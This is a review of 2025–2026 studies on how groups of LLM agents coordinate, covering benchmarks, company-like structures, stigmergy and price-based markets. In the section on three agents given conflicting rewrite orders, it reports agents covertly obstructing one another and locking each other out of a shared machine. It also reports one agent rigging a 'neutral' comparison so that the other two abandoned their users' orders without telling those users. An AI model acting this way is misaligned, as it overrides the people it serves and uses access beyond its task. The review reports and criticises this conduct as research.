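The single agent's score also falls, because each agent's share of the data stayed the same size, so the problems for 100 agents contained fifty times as much data as those for two. The groups never caught up with a single agent, even though dividing the data ought to help in this situation, and their disadvantage was greatest on the problems with the most interdependence. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern. Its success rate with 100 agents was still 41% on the simplest problems, but on the hardest it had fallen to zero by 50 agents.

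The agents were fairly good at working out who should talk to whom. Their instructions hinted at the structure of the problem but left the method to them. When looking for the largest number, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, which is the most efficient pattern. For running totals they mostly wrote to their neighbours, and for sorting they wrote to almost everyone. But when the agents' own choices made one of them an informal leader, performance on the hardest problems got worse, because that agent received more data than it could handle. Durfee had warned about this kind of overloaded hub.

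Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents communicate well but fail to combine what they learn. The evidence for this failure is fairly good. In 29% of the runs whose logs they classified, agents had received all the data and still calculated the wrong answer, for example 619 instead of 620. In 30% of runs, the agents did not agree on an answer. In one group of 100, 86 agents gave the same number and the other 14 gave eleven different ones.

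The evidence that agents communicate well is weaker. The most common failure, in 37% of runs, was that agents submitted an answer before they had gathered enough information. One agent answered after contacting 28 of the 100 agents. So the problem was partly that agents did not know when they had heard enough. Large groups also exchanged far fewer messages relative to the number of possible sender–recipient pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 agents sent about 14 messages each in groups of 100, compared with about 3 in groups of two, but this was only one message for every seven possible sender–recipient pairs.

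The test is stricter than many real jobs because every agent must have the final answer, while a company usually needs only one person to know the total. A short program would also avoid many of the arithmetic errors. Most importantly, Liu and colleagues left out closed models because of their cost and because nobody could verify the token counts their providers report.

### The hidden-profile test

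In August 2026, Anthropic tested its own models on a smaller problem of the same general kind, which psychologists call a hidden profile. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three good things about the first candidate, and each also knows a different, more important thing in favour of the second. The shared facts favour the wrong candidate, so the agents can find the right one only if they mention their private facts and take one another's seriously.

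In Anthropic's experiment, groups of four agents discussed choices like this about hiring, investments and property, and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes with each model. A majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents, and between 17% and 36% of the time in groups of the other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the agents could judge the evidence once they had it.

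With most of the models, discussion led to the right option less than half the time, which is worse than chance. Anthropic notes that human groups fail in a similar way, because they spend their time on what everyone already knows. People do not mention the facts that only they have, or do not press them once a consensus has formed. The similarity suggests that such failures do not come only from human ambition or poor memory.

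The result for Mythos 5 supports the opposing view, that better models learn to coordinate. Anthropic reports that performance on this test rises with a model's intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with its general conclusion that coordination does not naturally emerge from stronger intelligence. Both could be true if intelligence helps with this kind of discussion but not with every other kind of joint work. Even so, groups of Mythos 5 agents were wrong about 15% of the time on problems that a single agent with all the facts almost always solved. Each group also had only four agents choosing between two options, which is much simpler than coordinating 100 agents with a hundred different pieces of data.

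Telling agents to trust one another more would be unsafe, because an agent that believes every lone dissenter would do better on hidden profiles but worse against liars. Agents have to judge when a dissenter is worth believing. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Mythos 5 also did better on hidden profiles.

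### The failure records of 2025

Before these experiments, the best-known evidence on why groups of agents fail came from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They studied seven multi-agent systems built by other developers. Human experts read traces, complete records of what the agents wrote and did, and developed categories of failure from them. This stage covered 150 traces, according to the paper's conference version. The experts' labels agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then applied the categories to more than 1,600 traces.

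Cemri and colleagues listed 14 kinds of failure in three groups. In the October 2025 version of their paper, they attributed 44.2% of failures to system design, 32.3% to misalignment between agents and 23.5% to poor checking of the work. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes an earlier version, in which misalignment between agents made up 36.9%.

About a third of the failures therefore concerned coordination in the narrow sense, such as ignoring another agent's input or failing to ask for clarification. This share depends on how the researchers classified the failures. They counted a confused division of roles as a design failure, though it is also a failure to manage dependencies. Some of the other failures, such as repeating a step or no longer following instructions, can also occur with a single agent. The share also does not show how many tasks a single agent would have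 completed.

The seven systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. These rates describe particular systems running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, though writers still quote them as if they applied to groups of agents in general. Developers tested the systems on different tasks, so comparisons between the seven are also unreliable. Models have improved greatly since then, both alone and in groups. In Anthropic's game-building tests, for example, newer models merged most of their proposed changes, which older models had failed to do.

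The list of failures has held up better than the rates, but it too reflects the systems of its time, in which agents usually shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep private information and act for different people. Three of the original 14 failures, including losing the shared conversation history, do not occur in that setting. It also produces failures that are not on the original list, such as never discovering that another agent has the ability a task needs.

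## Experiments in which agents build on one another's work

Agents can ignore another agent's vote for a job candidate or its sum of a column of numbers, but when they write a program together, they have to build on one another's code. Researchers tested groups of coding agents on such work in 2026, with tasks ranging from a search in which agents hardly affected one another to a set of orders that no group could carry out in full.

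### Searching for flaws

Anthropic's search for security flaws is a useful baseline because the work was nearly pooled. Each of the 45 agents had its own virtual machine and reviewed the others' findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

The agents that worked without a forum had to stay within each project's core directories, and most of the group's advantage per token disappears if only flaws found there are counted. With Mythos Preview, the group then found about 5 flaws per million tokens and the separate agents about 3, which Anthropic regards as comparable. This comparison is slightly unfair to both, because it still counts the tokens the group spent outside the core directories, and because each separate agent had to search an assigned section while the group could pick the most promising files.

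Similar rates make sense for pooled work, because reading code and testing possible flaws takes an agent about as many tokens whether or not other agents are searching elsewhere. The group's total also rose at a roughly constant rate, so the agents had not yet run out of flaws to find.

The group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary because only 12 flaws turned up in both sets, but those 12 are more than half of what the separate agents found, so the separate agents added only 9 flaws to the group's total.

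The agents in the group built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that this kind of coordination will eventually beat uncoordinated search. Testing whether it already helps would require running 45 agents that are free to search anywhere but have no forum. The choice of model probably mattered more than the forum, since a group running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

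### Building a game

The game was much harder to coordinate. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent again had its own virtual machine, and each group had a forum and a store of shared code. Anthropic tested five models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5.

Two measures describe how the agents worked together. The first is the share of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code, which take effect only when merged) that the group had merged by the end. The second is a code-sharing score. For each file an agent worked on, Anthropic took the proportion that other agents had written, then averaged these proportions, weighting each file by the proportion the agent had written itself. If *p* is the proportion of a file that the agent wrote, the score is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over its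 files, divided by the sum of *p*. An agent that wrote one whole file and a tenth of another scores 0.08, while one that wrote a tenth of each of ten files scores 0.9.

Agents running the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, edited the same files. Many of their changes conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. In groups of 80, the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980 pull requests and the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876, but they merged few of them. The share of pull requests merged fell steeply as groups grew from 10 agents to 80.

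Each agent opened about one pull request an hour, so the whole group opened one about every 45 seconds. The earlier staleness calculation suggests that if the group had merged them all, an agent that spent an hour on a change would almost always have been working on outdated code. Agents running on the same model also tend to make near-identical choices, which makes collisions more likely.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high share of its pull requests and also had a relatively high code-sharing score, though code sharing was low for all five models. Sonnet 5 was the newest of the five, but Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized line, so general ability alone does not seem to explain its success.

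Anthropic may be too harsh in treating the separate files as a failure to work together. A team that followed Parnas's advice, with private modules and fixed ways of using them, would also get a low code-sharing score, even though its members were coordinating well. The score therefore doesn't show whether the parts worked together, and neither does the merged share, because a change can merge cleanly and still break the game.

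The quality of the games should have shown whether sharing files led to a better product than keeping them separate, but the games were poor with every model. They ran at a speed that didn't suit people, had baffling interfaces and were hard to learn. Anthropic blames this partly on the models' poor taste in games. If so, weak design skills may have hidden any benefit of Sonnet 5's better coordination, and the experiment cannot show whether sharing files improved the product.

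The company also varied the instructions. In the basic version, it told agents to form teams and work together. In another, it listed the teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. In a third, it named one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The results differed little, and the games were bad in all three versions. But because the company changed only the instructions and not what each agent was able to do, the results are weak evidence about structures that software enforces.

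### Pairs of agents with linked features

The game experiment did not include a single agent doing the same job for comparison. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did include one in *CooperBench*, which uses 652 smaller tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. For each of 34 starting points, they wrote between two and twelve new features that could coexist in one program. Any two features from the same set make one task.

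Each of the two agents receives one feature to implement and works on its own copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time but cannot see each other's edits. At the end, a program merges the two sets of edits, and a small model repairs trivial conflicts such as differences in indentation. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. In 77% of the tasks, the researchers' solutions to the two features conflict, so the agents usually have to coordinate their edits.

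Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent writing both features. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

Messages helped less than the researchers expected. Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, which reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents who sent a plan in their first message had conflicts in 29% of runs, compared with 52% for the others. Most of the useful messages were about where each agent would edit. In one case, two agents divided up the lines of a file and their edits merged, but the combined code failed because they had never discussed which values it should use.

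Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs closely to find the underlying causes:

- In 42%, an agent carried on as if work that its partner had clearly announced did not exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, or promised something that its partner could not check.
- In 26%, the communication itself broke down, for example when an agent did not answer a direct question.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an agent that warned its partner not to add a section of code because the two versions would clash. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, and did. The researchers think developers will have to train models to work with others, and that better prompts will not fix the problem.

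Groups of two, three and four agents also attempted 46 relatively easy tasks, with success rates of 68.6%, 46.5% and 30.0% respectively. If each extra agent brings an extra feature, success would probably fall even with perfect coordination, because all the features have to pass. If every feature had the same independent chance of passing, a rate of 68.6% for two agents would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. If instead every pair of agents had an independent 68.6% chance of writing compatible code, the rates would be 32% and 10%, because three agents make three pairs and four make six. The measured rates lie between these predictions, which suggests that there is a real coordination loss but that it grows more slowly than the number of pairs.

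In the version of the study that Khatua and colleagues presented at a conference in October 2026, pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks of the same kind under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. Splitting the work was therefore not enough to cause the agents' failures. This counts against the view that agents run into trouble for the same reasons as people.

### Newer models and faulty tasks

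The makers of the benchmark ran it again in May 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, comparing a single agent, two equal peers, and a pair in which one agent led the other. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later recalculated the scores without the tasks they judged faulty. The equal peers still did worse than the single agent, succeeding on 59% of the remaining tasks, while the pair with a leader did better, at 74%.

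Coordination also failed in new ways. CooperBench (2026) reports that the peers submitted identical code in 32% of the tasks. They could now copy each other's changes, and both ended up with the solution to one feature and lost the other. In the led team, most of the remaining failures occurred because the leader combined the two features badly or only in part. The leader was a single point of failure, much like the overloaded hubs that Durfee described.

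The audit by Du and colleagues removed 183 of the 652 tasks, or 28%. In nine of these tasks, an option was named "compress" in the instructions but "compression" in the hidden tests. In eleven others, the tests required the exact words "Editing failed", which were not in the instructions. Such faults make the original success rates too low. They probably do not explain why pairs did worse than single agents, because most of them would make both fail.

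Du and colleagues had an interest in the outcome of the audit. They carried it out while testing their own system, Relic, which had passed only 21 of the tasks they removed. However, they applied the same exclusions to every system. Relic lets agents propose working rules, which software then enforces. The fairest test of Relic used Opus 4.6 for every arrangement on the same 47 tasks. One agent solved 26, two agents working as ordinary peers solved 13, and two agents using Relic solved 28.

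The difference between 28 and 26 is too small to show that two agents are better than one. The much larger difference between 13 and 28 shows that the loss was not a fixed property of the model, since the same model lost half its success rate in one arrangement and none in another.

### Agents that do not know about each other

Agents in CooperBench were told that they had a partner. In a large company, two developers may each give a task to an agent without the developers or the agents knowing about each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces 155 tasks for this situation.

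In 70 tasks the requests are linked because the two pieces of code must share an interface, such as a function that one agent writes and the other calls. In the other 85 the requests clash. For example, one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalisation and another wants it sorted in descending order. Both agents rewrite the same line, and neither version does what the other developer asked. The researchers checked that one piece of code could satisfy both requests and that merging the two solutions could not.

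The table shows how often Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests. It covers 50 clashing and 35 linked tasks.

| Arrangement | Clashing requests | Linked requests |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| At the same time, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| At the same time, aware but unable to communicate | 26% | 60% |
| At the same time, with messages | 20% | 63% |
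| At the same time, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% |

Telling agents about each other, or giving them a simple message channel, made little difference, and the small gains could be due to chance. Agents did better, at 32% and 77%, with a different message system that required them to announce each change and agree on it with the other agent before continuing. On the clashing tasks, however, this system used more than twice as many tokens as giving both requests to one agent.

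In 88% of conversations about clashing requests, the agents discussed the disputed code. But they left about a third of the messages unread, and read less than a quarter before making their own first edit. They checked for messages mainly at the start of their work, when the useful ones had not yet arrived, and at the end, when it was too late to use them.

Working one after the other recovered most of the loss and used about as many tokens as working at the same time. In Gunther's terms, it accepts more waiting in return for fewer inconsistencies. That trade-off is good for two agents but poor for a hundred, since the last would wait for 99 others. On clashing tasks, the second agent still overwrote the first one's work in 23% of handovers. Overwriting became more common when the second agent could see the history of earlier edits, apparently because it mistook the first agent's changes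 for a failed attempt at its own task.

Agents did much better when each knew the other's task. In those cases, they usually agreed that one of them would own the disputed code. Runs with an agreed owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% without one. In 15% of the conversations, one agent took over both requests and the other withdrew, which solves the problem but gains nothing from having a second agent.

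### Skill or coordination

A group can fail because its members coordinate badly or because they are bad at the work, and a single success rate does not distinguish the two. Mediratta and colleagues separated them better than most by testing each agent's code on its own before testing the combination. When one agent handled both requests, 92% of the failures involved code that did not meet the specification. When two agents worked at the same time on clashing requests, 58% of the failures appeared only in the combination, after each agent's code had passed its own tests.

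When the researchers also let agents correct their code against the tests, one agent with both requests succeeded on 98% of the clashing tasks, while two unaware agents, each with the tests for its own request, succeeded on 38%. This is good evidence that a lack of coordination caused most of the gap. Khatua and colleagues similarly found that pairs of agents running on the best models they tested failed about half the time, even when each agent could write its own feature alone.

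A gain from teamwork can mislead in the same way. In *TeamBench* (2026), agents with separate roles shared a task, and models that did badly alone often gained most from the team. Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 percentage points, while Opus 4.7, the strongest model, gained only 2. The extra agents may have made up for weak planning without coordinating especially well. Chance may also explain part of the pattern, because a model that was unlucky in its solo test has more room to improve.

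Mediratta and colleagues' results held when they repeated the test with three open-weight models from other developers, in two programs for running agents. On average, success fell from 60% with one agent to 19% with two unaware agents on clashing requests, and from 72% to 53% on linked requests.

A more serious limit is that the researchers chose tasks that required coordination, as in CooperBench. The results show how well agents handle conflicts but not how often conflicts arise. In a large program, many pairs of requests affect unrelated files. The tests are also short and involve few agents, so errors that build up over weeks of work would not appear in them.

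### Three agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic also tested instructions that could not all be carried out, unlike two requests to change how a list is sorted, which can both succeed with the right code. It assigned three copies of the same model to one Python program and told each to rewrite it in a different language. At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model.

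With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately impeding them. They obstructed one another's work and protected their own, sometimes covertly. Anthropic sorted the runs into four kinds by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if they all agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs did not settle.

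Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours, but dozens of runs with the two oldest models remained unresolved.

The figure for Mythos 5 is good evidence that a newer model can end a conflict without a structure designed for it. But it does not mean that 98% of the runs were peaceful, because in some an agent locked the others out first and restored their access later. Anthropic concludes that willingness to cooperate does not simply rise with other abilities, and that a more capable agent can also use force sooner.

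Much of the trouble came from the agents' situation rather than poor communication. They had no common superior and no rule about whose order took priority, but each had enough control over the shared computer to exclude the others. In a company, two employees with incompatible orders can take the conflict to a manager above both, and Galbraith expected a hierarchy to handle exceptions of this kind. Giving only one agent permission to replace the program would also have prevented much of the fighting, although somebody would still have had to choose the agent.

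In many of the truces, the agents explained their orders, removed the code they had used against one another and asked a person to decide. They had worked out for themselves that the dispute needed an authority, which supports the view that capable models can organise themselves, but they still relied on a person to settle it.

Mythos 5 agents sometimes settled which language to use without involving a person. In several runs they agreed to compare how well the program performed in each language and keep the best version. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two stopped following their users' orders.

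This worked well as coordination, since it ended the conflict and left one working program, but it is more troubling as a way of following instructions because two users were overruled without knowing that a decision was being made. A company might prefer three agents that stopped and asked, even if the program stayed in Python for another day. Counting both outcomes as truces hides this difference.

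Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, but tested only Claude models, and all three agents in each run were copies of the same model. Such copies may more easily recognise one another's reasons and agree on a fair test than agents from rival companies would, particularly if those companies had paid for different results.

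## Tests of company-like and other structures for AI agents

A shared manager could have settled the dispute between the three agents rewriting one program. Companies also have ways to prevent such clashes, and researchers have begun to copy these methods and test whether groups of agents do better with them.

### Five ways to coordinate

The management theorist Henry Mintzberg argued in *The Structuring of Organizations* (1979) that organisations coordinate work by five basic methods. These methods resemble the five designs that Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes for developers.

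| Mintzberg's mechanism | Example among people | Closest pattern for agents | How the pattern tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual adjustment | two people paddling a canoe | shared state: agents read and write one common store, without a coordinator | agents duplicate work or react to one another's notes endlessly |
| Direct supervision | a foreman giving orders | orchestrator and subagents: each subagent does one short task and then stops | details get lost on their way through the orchestrator |
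| Standardised work | assembly instructions | message bus: a router sends each kind of event to the agents that handle it | a misrouted event goes unhandled and nobody notices |
| Standardised outputs | a taxi passenger who names the destination but not the route | generator and verifier: one agent produces a result and another checks it against set criteria | a verifier with vague criteria approves everything |
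| Standardised skills | a surgeon and an anaesthetist who hardly need to talk | agent teams: long-lived agents take whole jobs from a queue and work alone | two agents unknowingly make incompatible changes |

Anthropic does not use Mintzberg's terms. The matches for standardised work and standardised skills are loose, because a message bus standardises which agent receives work but not how the agent does it, and agent teams also have a coordinator.

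Each pattern suits a different kind of dependence between agents. An orchestrator works well for reviewing a proposed code change, because separate agents can check its security, tests, style and architecture. But if the security agent finds a flaw that matters to the architecture agent, the orchestrator has to notice this and pass the finding on. When agents need one another's findings throughout the work, Anthropic recommends shared state. Thompson likewise matched reciprocal work with mutual adjustment.

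For most purposes, Anthropic advises developers to start with an orchestrator and to change the design only when they see it working poorly. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used a layered version in which planner agents create tasks for workers. Anthropic's advice is plausible, but the company gives no measurements to support it. How well the advice works also depends on the model used as the orchestrator, since *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found substantial differences in how well models orchestrate other agents.

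### A company of eight agents

*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) arranges AI agents like a small company with three layers. In the top layer, a chief executive, a technology chief and an operations chief plan the work and decide how much effort to put into each question. In the middle layer, a drafter writes an answer, and a reviewer and a specialist may help improve it. In the bottom layer, one agent writes the final answer in the form the test requires, and another checks the format.

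For comparison, the researchers also tested a single agent and a flat group made up of the same agents. In the flat group, seven agents discussed the question as equals for up to three rounds, and the eighth only checked the format at the end.

The tests used three sets of questions. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs, SQuAD 2.0 questions are about a passage that may not contain the answer, and MuSR questions are puzzles within long stories, such as murder mysteries. The table gives scores out of 100 for the single agent, the flat group and the hierarchy, in that order.

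| Test | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 51 / 50 / 69 | 38 / 48 / 58 | 12 / 15 / 33 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 31 / 29 / 63 | 27 / 31 / 63 | 25 / 28 / 45 |
| MuSR | 29 / 62 / 65 | 51 / 69 / 60 | 10 / 37 / 34 |

The hierarchy beat the single agent in all nine cases and the flat group in seven. It used 46% to 79% fewer tokens than the flat group but 4 to 22 times as many as the single agent, so the comparison with the single agent was not made at equal token use. Some of those tokens were unnecessary, since under the tightest limits the hierarchy scored about as well on SQuAD 2.0 with less than half as many, though still more than three times as many as a single agent used.

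Much of the hierarchy's gain may have come from better-formed answers rather than better reasoning. On SQuAD 2.0, the single agents never said that a question had no answer. The flat groups said so for at most 3% of the unanswerable questions, and the hierarchy for 19% to 37%. If half the questions had no answer, this difference would explain about 18 points of the hierarchy's 32-point lead over the flat group with GPT-OSS-120B.

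The scores on MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0 also depend on how many words an answer shares with the correct one, so wordy answers lose marks. A ten-word reply that contains the correct two-word answer scores 33 out of 100. In the hierarchy, an agent whose job was to meet the test's requirements made the final decision, while in the flat group that agent was one of seven contributors. Wang and colleagues report smaller gains on multiple-choice tests and suggest that coordination can contribute less when the options are fixed, but fixed options also leave less room for a badly worded answer.

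### Agents that choose their own roles

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The study reports more than 25,000 runs (its tables list 20,810) with eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were artificial business problems, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. Dochkina gives detailed results for four ways of organising the agents:

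- With a coordinator, one agent assigns roles to all the others, who then work at the same time.
- In the sequential arrangement, agents work in a fixed order. Each sees everything that the earlier agents have finished, then chooses its own role or decides not to contribute.
- In the broadcast arrangement, all agents announce the roles they intend to take, then make their final choices at the same time.
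- In the shared arrangement, agents see which roles others took in earlier tasks, but all of them decide independently and at once.

The widely quoted 14% gain of the sequential arrangement over the coordinator comes from tests with 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, not from all 25,000 runs. Another AI model scored the solutions on four criteria, with up to four points for each. The sequential groups averaged 14 points out of 16, and the groups with a coordinator averaged about 12.3. With DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, the gain was about 12%. Each model attempted 120 tasks.

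The winning groups were only partly self-organised, because Dochkina fixed the order of work and decided what each agent saw. The shared arrangement gave agents the most freedom and did worst. In a pilot with eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, it scored 0.503 on a scale from 0.25 to 1, compared with 0.640 for the coordinator and 0.724 for the sequential arrangement. Agents often duplicated one another's roles because they could not see what the others were doing.

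The 14% also reflects two differences between the arrangements. Sequential agents chose their own roles and could read finished work, while agents under the coordinator worked in parallel without seeing one another's results. In a separate test that changed only whether agents chose their roles, free choice raised quality by 3.5% with Sonnet 4.6 but lowered it by 9.6% with GLM-5. Yet GLM-5 gained 12% from the sequential arrangement. Seeing finished work therefore probably mattered more than choosing roles, though the two tests used groups of different sizes. Dochkina also attributes the advantage mainly to the information agents received.

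Groups of 256 agents scored 0.967, about the same as groups of 64 (0.964), but cost 4.6 times as much. This is weak evidence that self-organisation works at scale, because the tasks were the simplest in the study and about 45% of the 256 agents did nothing. Having agents work strictly one after another would also be slow in large groups. If each agent took one minute, 16 agents would finish in 16 minutes, but 256 would need more than four hours.

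### Why the two studies disagree less than their titles

| | Wang and colleagues | Dochkina, main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | questions with known answers | artificial business problems |
| Models | GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5 |
| Group size | up to 8 | 16 |
| Scoring | comparison with the correct answer | marks from another AI model |
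| The hierarchy | managers plan, then drafting, review and the final answer follow in order | a coordinator assigns roles, then all agents work at once |
| The alternative | seven equals discuss for up to three rounds | agents work in a fixed order and choose their own roles |
| Better result | hierarchy, in 7 of 9 cases | the alternative, with all three models |

In both studies, agents usually did best when they passed finished work from one to another in a set order. In this respect, the hierarchy in *OrgAgent* is more like Dochkina's sequential groups than Dochkina's coordinator, which assigned roles and then left the agents to work without seeing each other's output. The studies' main findings conflict mostly because the researchers used "hierarchy" to mean different things.

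Neither study shows how to organise agents that build one large program. Each group produced a single answer or plan, and an agent seldom had to redo its part because another agent had changed its own. Most dependencies between agents were sequential, or became sequential once the researchers had fixed an order.

### Separating people, mechanism and algorithm

Wang's hierarchy and flat group differed in several ways at once, as did Dochkina's arrangements. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces software that can separately vary the team's membership, including each agent's role and model; the coordination mechanism, which is one of Mintzberg's five; and the algorithm that turns the members' contributions into a result, such as a vote or a debate. A user can also name one agent as accountable for the result, as companies do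 in charts of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed.

The most informative experiment changed only which agent was labelled accountable. In voting and debate the software ignores this label, so teams with different accountable agents were identical in practice. Yet their scores on ten school maths problems typically differed by 0.17 within a single run, or nearly two problems out of ten. In another comparison, changing the whole organisation moved scores on such problems by up to 0.20. This is hardly more than the difference that chance produced between identical teams, though Chen and colleagues treat it as direct evidence that organisation matters.

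The accountability label did matter in an algorithm where the accountable agent writes the final answer from the others' drafts. Moving the label from the chair (running GLM-5.2) to the critic (running a DeepSeek model) raised the average score from 0.34 to 0.48 on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several texts. The critic's version scored higher in all three repeats. Moving the label had no consistent effect in a control algorithm where the chair always wrote the answer. The label therefore made a difference by changing which model wrote the answer, not by making an agent more careful.

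It was also hard to predict which model should write the team's final answer. Working alone on HotpotQA, GLM-5.2 scored 0.53 and the DeepSeek model 0.50, but the team did better when the DeepSeek model wrote the answer. Both models scored higher alone than either version of the team. Across five benchmarks, no algorithm clearly beat the best single model. The only lead was 0.54 against 0.53, on ten questions.

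Chen and colleagues did not test Mintzberg's mechanisms separately, although their software allows it. The software gives agents the chosen mechanism only as context, so "direct supervision" does not by itself give a supervisor power over the others. Anthropic's chief-executive prompt in the game experiment had the same weakness and had little effect.

Since the best arrangement varied with the task and the model, Chen and colleagues propose letting software learn which algorithm to use. In a simulation, their method chose the best one for 82% of tasks towards the end of training and earned more than any fixed choice. However, they had set each algorithm's quality themselves, based on earlier studies. Their trials with real models lasted only 18 and 20 tasks.

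### Coordination through a shared environment

Ants find short routes to food without a supervisor or a plan. Each ant leaves a scent on its path, others follow and strengthen it, and the most efficient routes end up with the strongest scent. Biologists call this stigmergy. In *Stigmergy*, Heylighen explains that the environment stores the results of past actions and guides later ones, so individuals need not communicate directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories and task queues as equivalents of this environment for AI agents.

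In August 2026, Pal, Wang and Buehler of MIT tested this idea in a simulated world called SwarmWorld. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), hundreds of agents started out identical, saw only their surroundings, and built devices that stayed in place for others to find. They also wrote the programs that controlled the devices. The researchers then removed the agents and used a simulator to test whether the devices still worked under disturbances the agents had not met.

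Agents came to specialise as explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators without being assigned roles. Most reuse of technology began when an agent came across an existing device, not when another agent described it. The shared societies built a broader and more resilient range of devices than agents searching separately, but separate search remained competitive for the single best device. Downes (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that this is a "bounded form of swarm advantage". Interaction helps most when agents must build and maintain many technologies together.

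The mature societies formed clusters of related technology, with a few hubs and links between clusters, much like Simon's nearly decomposable systems. This is good evidence that agents can develop roles and structure without an organisation chart. But the researchers had designed the world, including the actions available to agents and the test of what worked. In shared software, a component that works on its own may still break somebody else's, and agents need some way to find that out.

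Another experiment found that communication helped agents more in setting records. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) had agents search for models of an exotic electronic material with better properties. Groups whose agents communicated reached each level of performance hours before isolated agents, some of which never reached it. The isolated agents also worked longer and used more of their quotas, so the groups' advantage did not come from using more resources. Agents in the groups interacted mainly by citing one another's posts, and in most groups at least half of these citations occurred in the first two hours. Sharing early results may have saved agents from exploring poor options one at a time.

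Developers can combine a shared environment with a hierarchy. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) proposes that agents post problems on a common board and fix them through pull requests, while a manager agent sets priorities and other agents review each change before it is merged. The review is included because teams without central checks can spread errors. In Mintzberg's terms, this design adds direct supervision and standardised outputs to mutual adjustment.

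### Coordination through prices

Markets coordinate people who never meet. When demand for rooms rises, hotels can charge more and hire more staff without the guests or new cleaners needing to know why. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) studied whether agents would respond in this way. They put 100 agents in a simulation of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, where the agents worked, shopped and in some cases owned businesses, and the software tracked every rupee.

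The researchers compared runs in which one tourist arrived every two hours with runs in which six arrived every hour, a twelvefold difference. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high with more tourists, because 1.5 times as many businesses made sales and each took in about three times as much. Total wages were only 1.03 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both sets of runs, owners changed the prices of about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on sale.

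Money given directly to agents hardly circulated either. When 20 agents each received 5,000 rupees, they still held 97% of the money almost two simulated weeks later. People typically spend 20% to 50% of such a windfall.

This is weak evidence against markets as a way to coordinate agents. Agents used the tool for setting prices about 18 times in some 28,000 actions per run, and Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that prices were sticky partly by design. The town had 762 businesses, and only some of the 100 agents owned one, so many prices may have had no agent able to change them. The researchers did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would have changed the result. Replacing one fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, with another, gpt-oss-20b, affected every outcome they measured.

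Still, the result suggests that giving agents money and a way to set prices is not enough to make a market work. They also need either a reason to set them or an auction in which software adjusts the price automatically.

### Whether agents need an organisation

The experiments suggest that agents sharing a task need a way to determine what each of them sees, when it acts and whose version counts. They do not seem to need a company's job titles or layers of management for this. A fixed order of work was sufficient in Dochkina's groups, and a common physical world provided much of what was needed in SwarmWorld. The groups whose agents had the most freedom and could not see one another's current work did worst.

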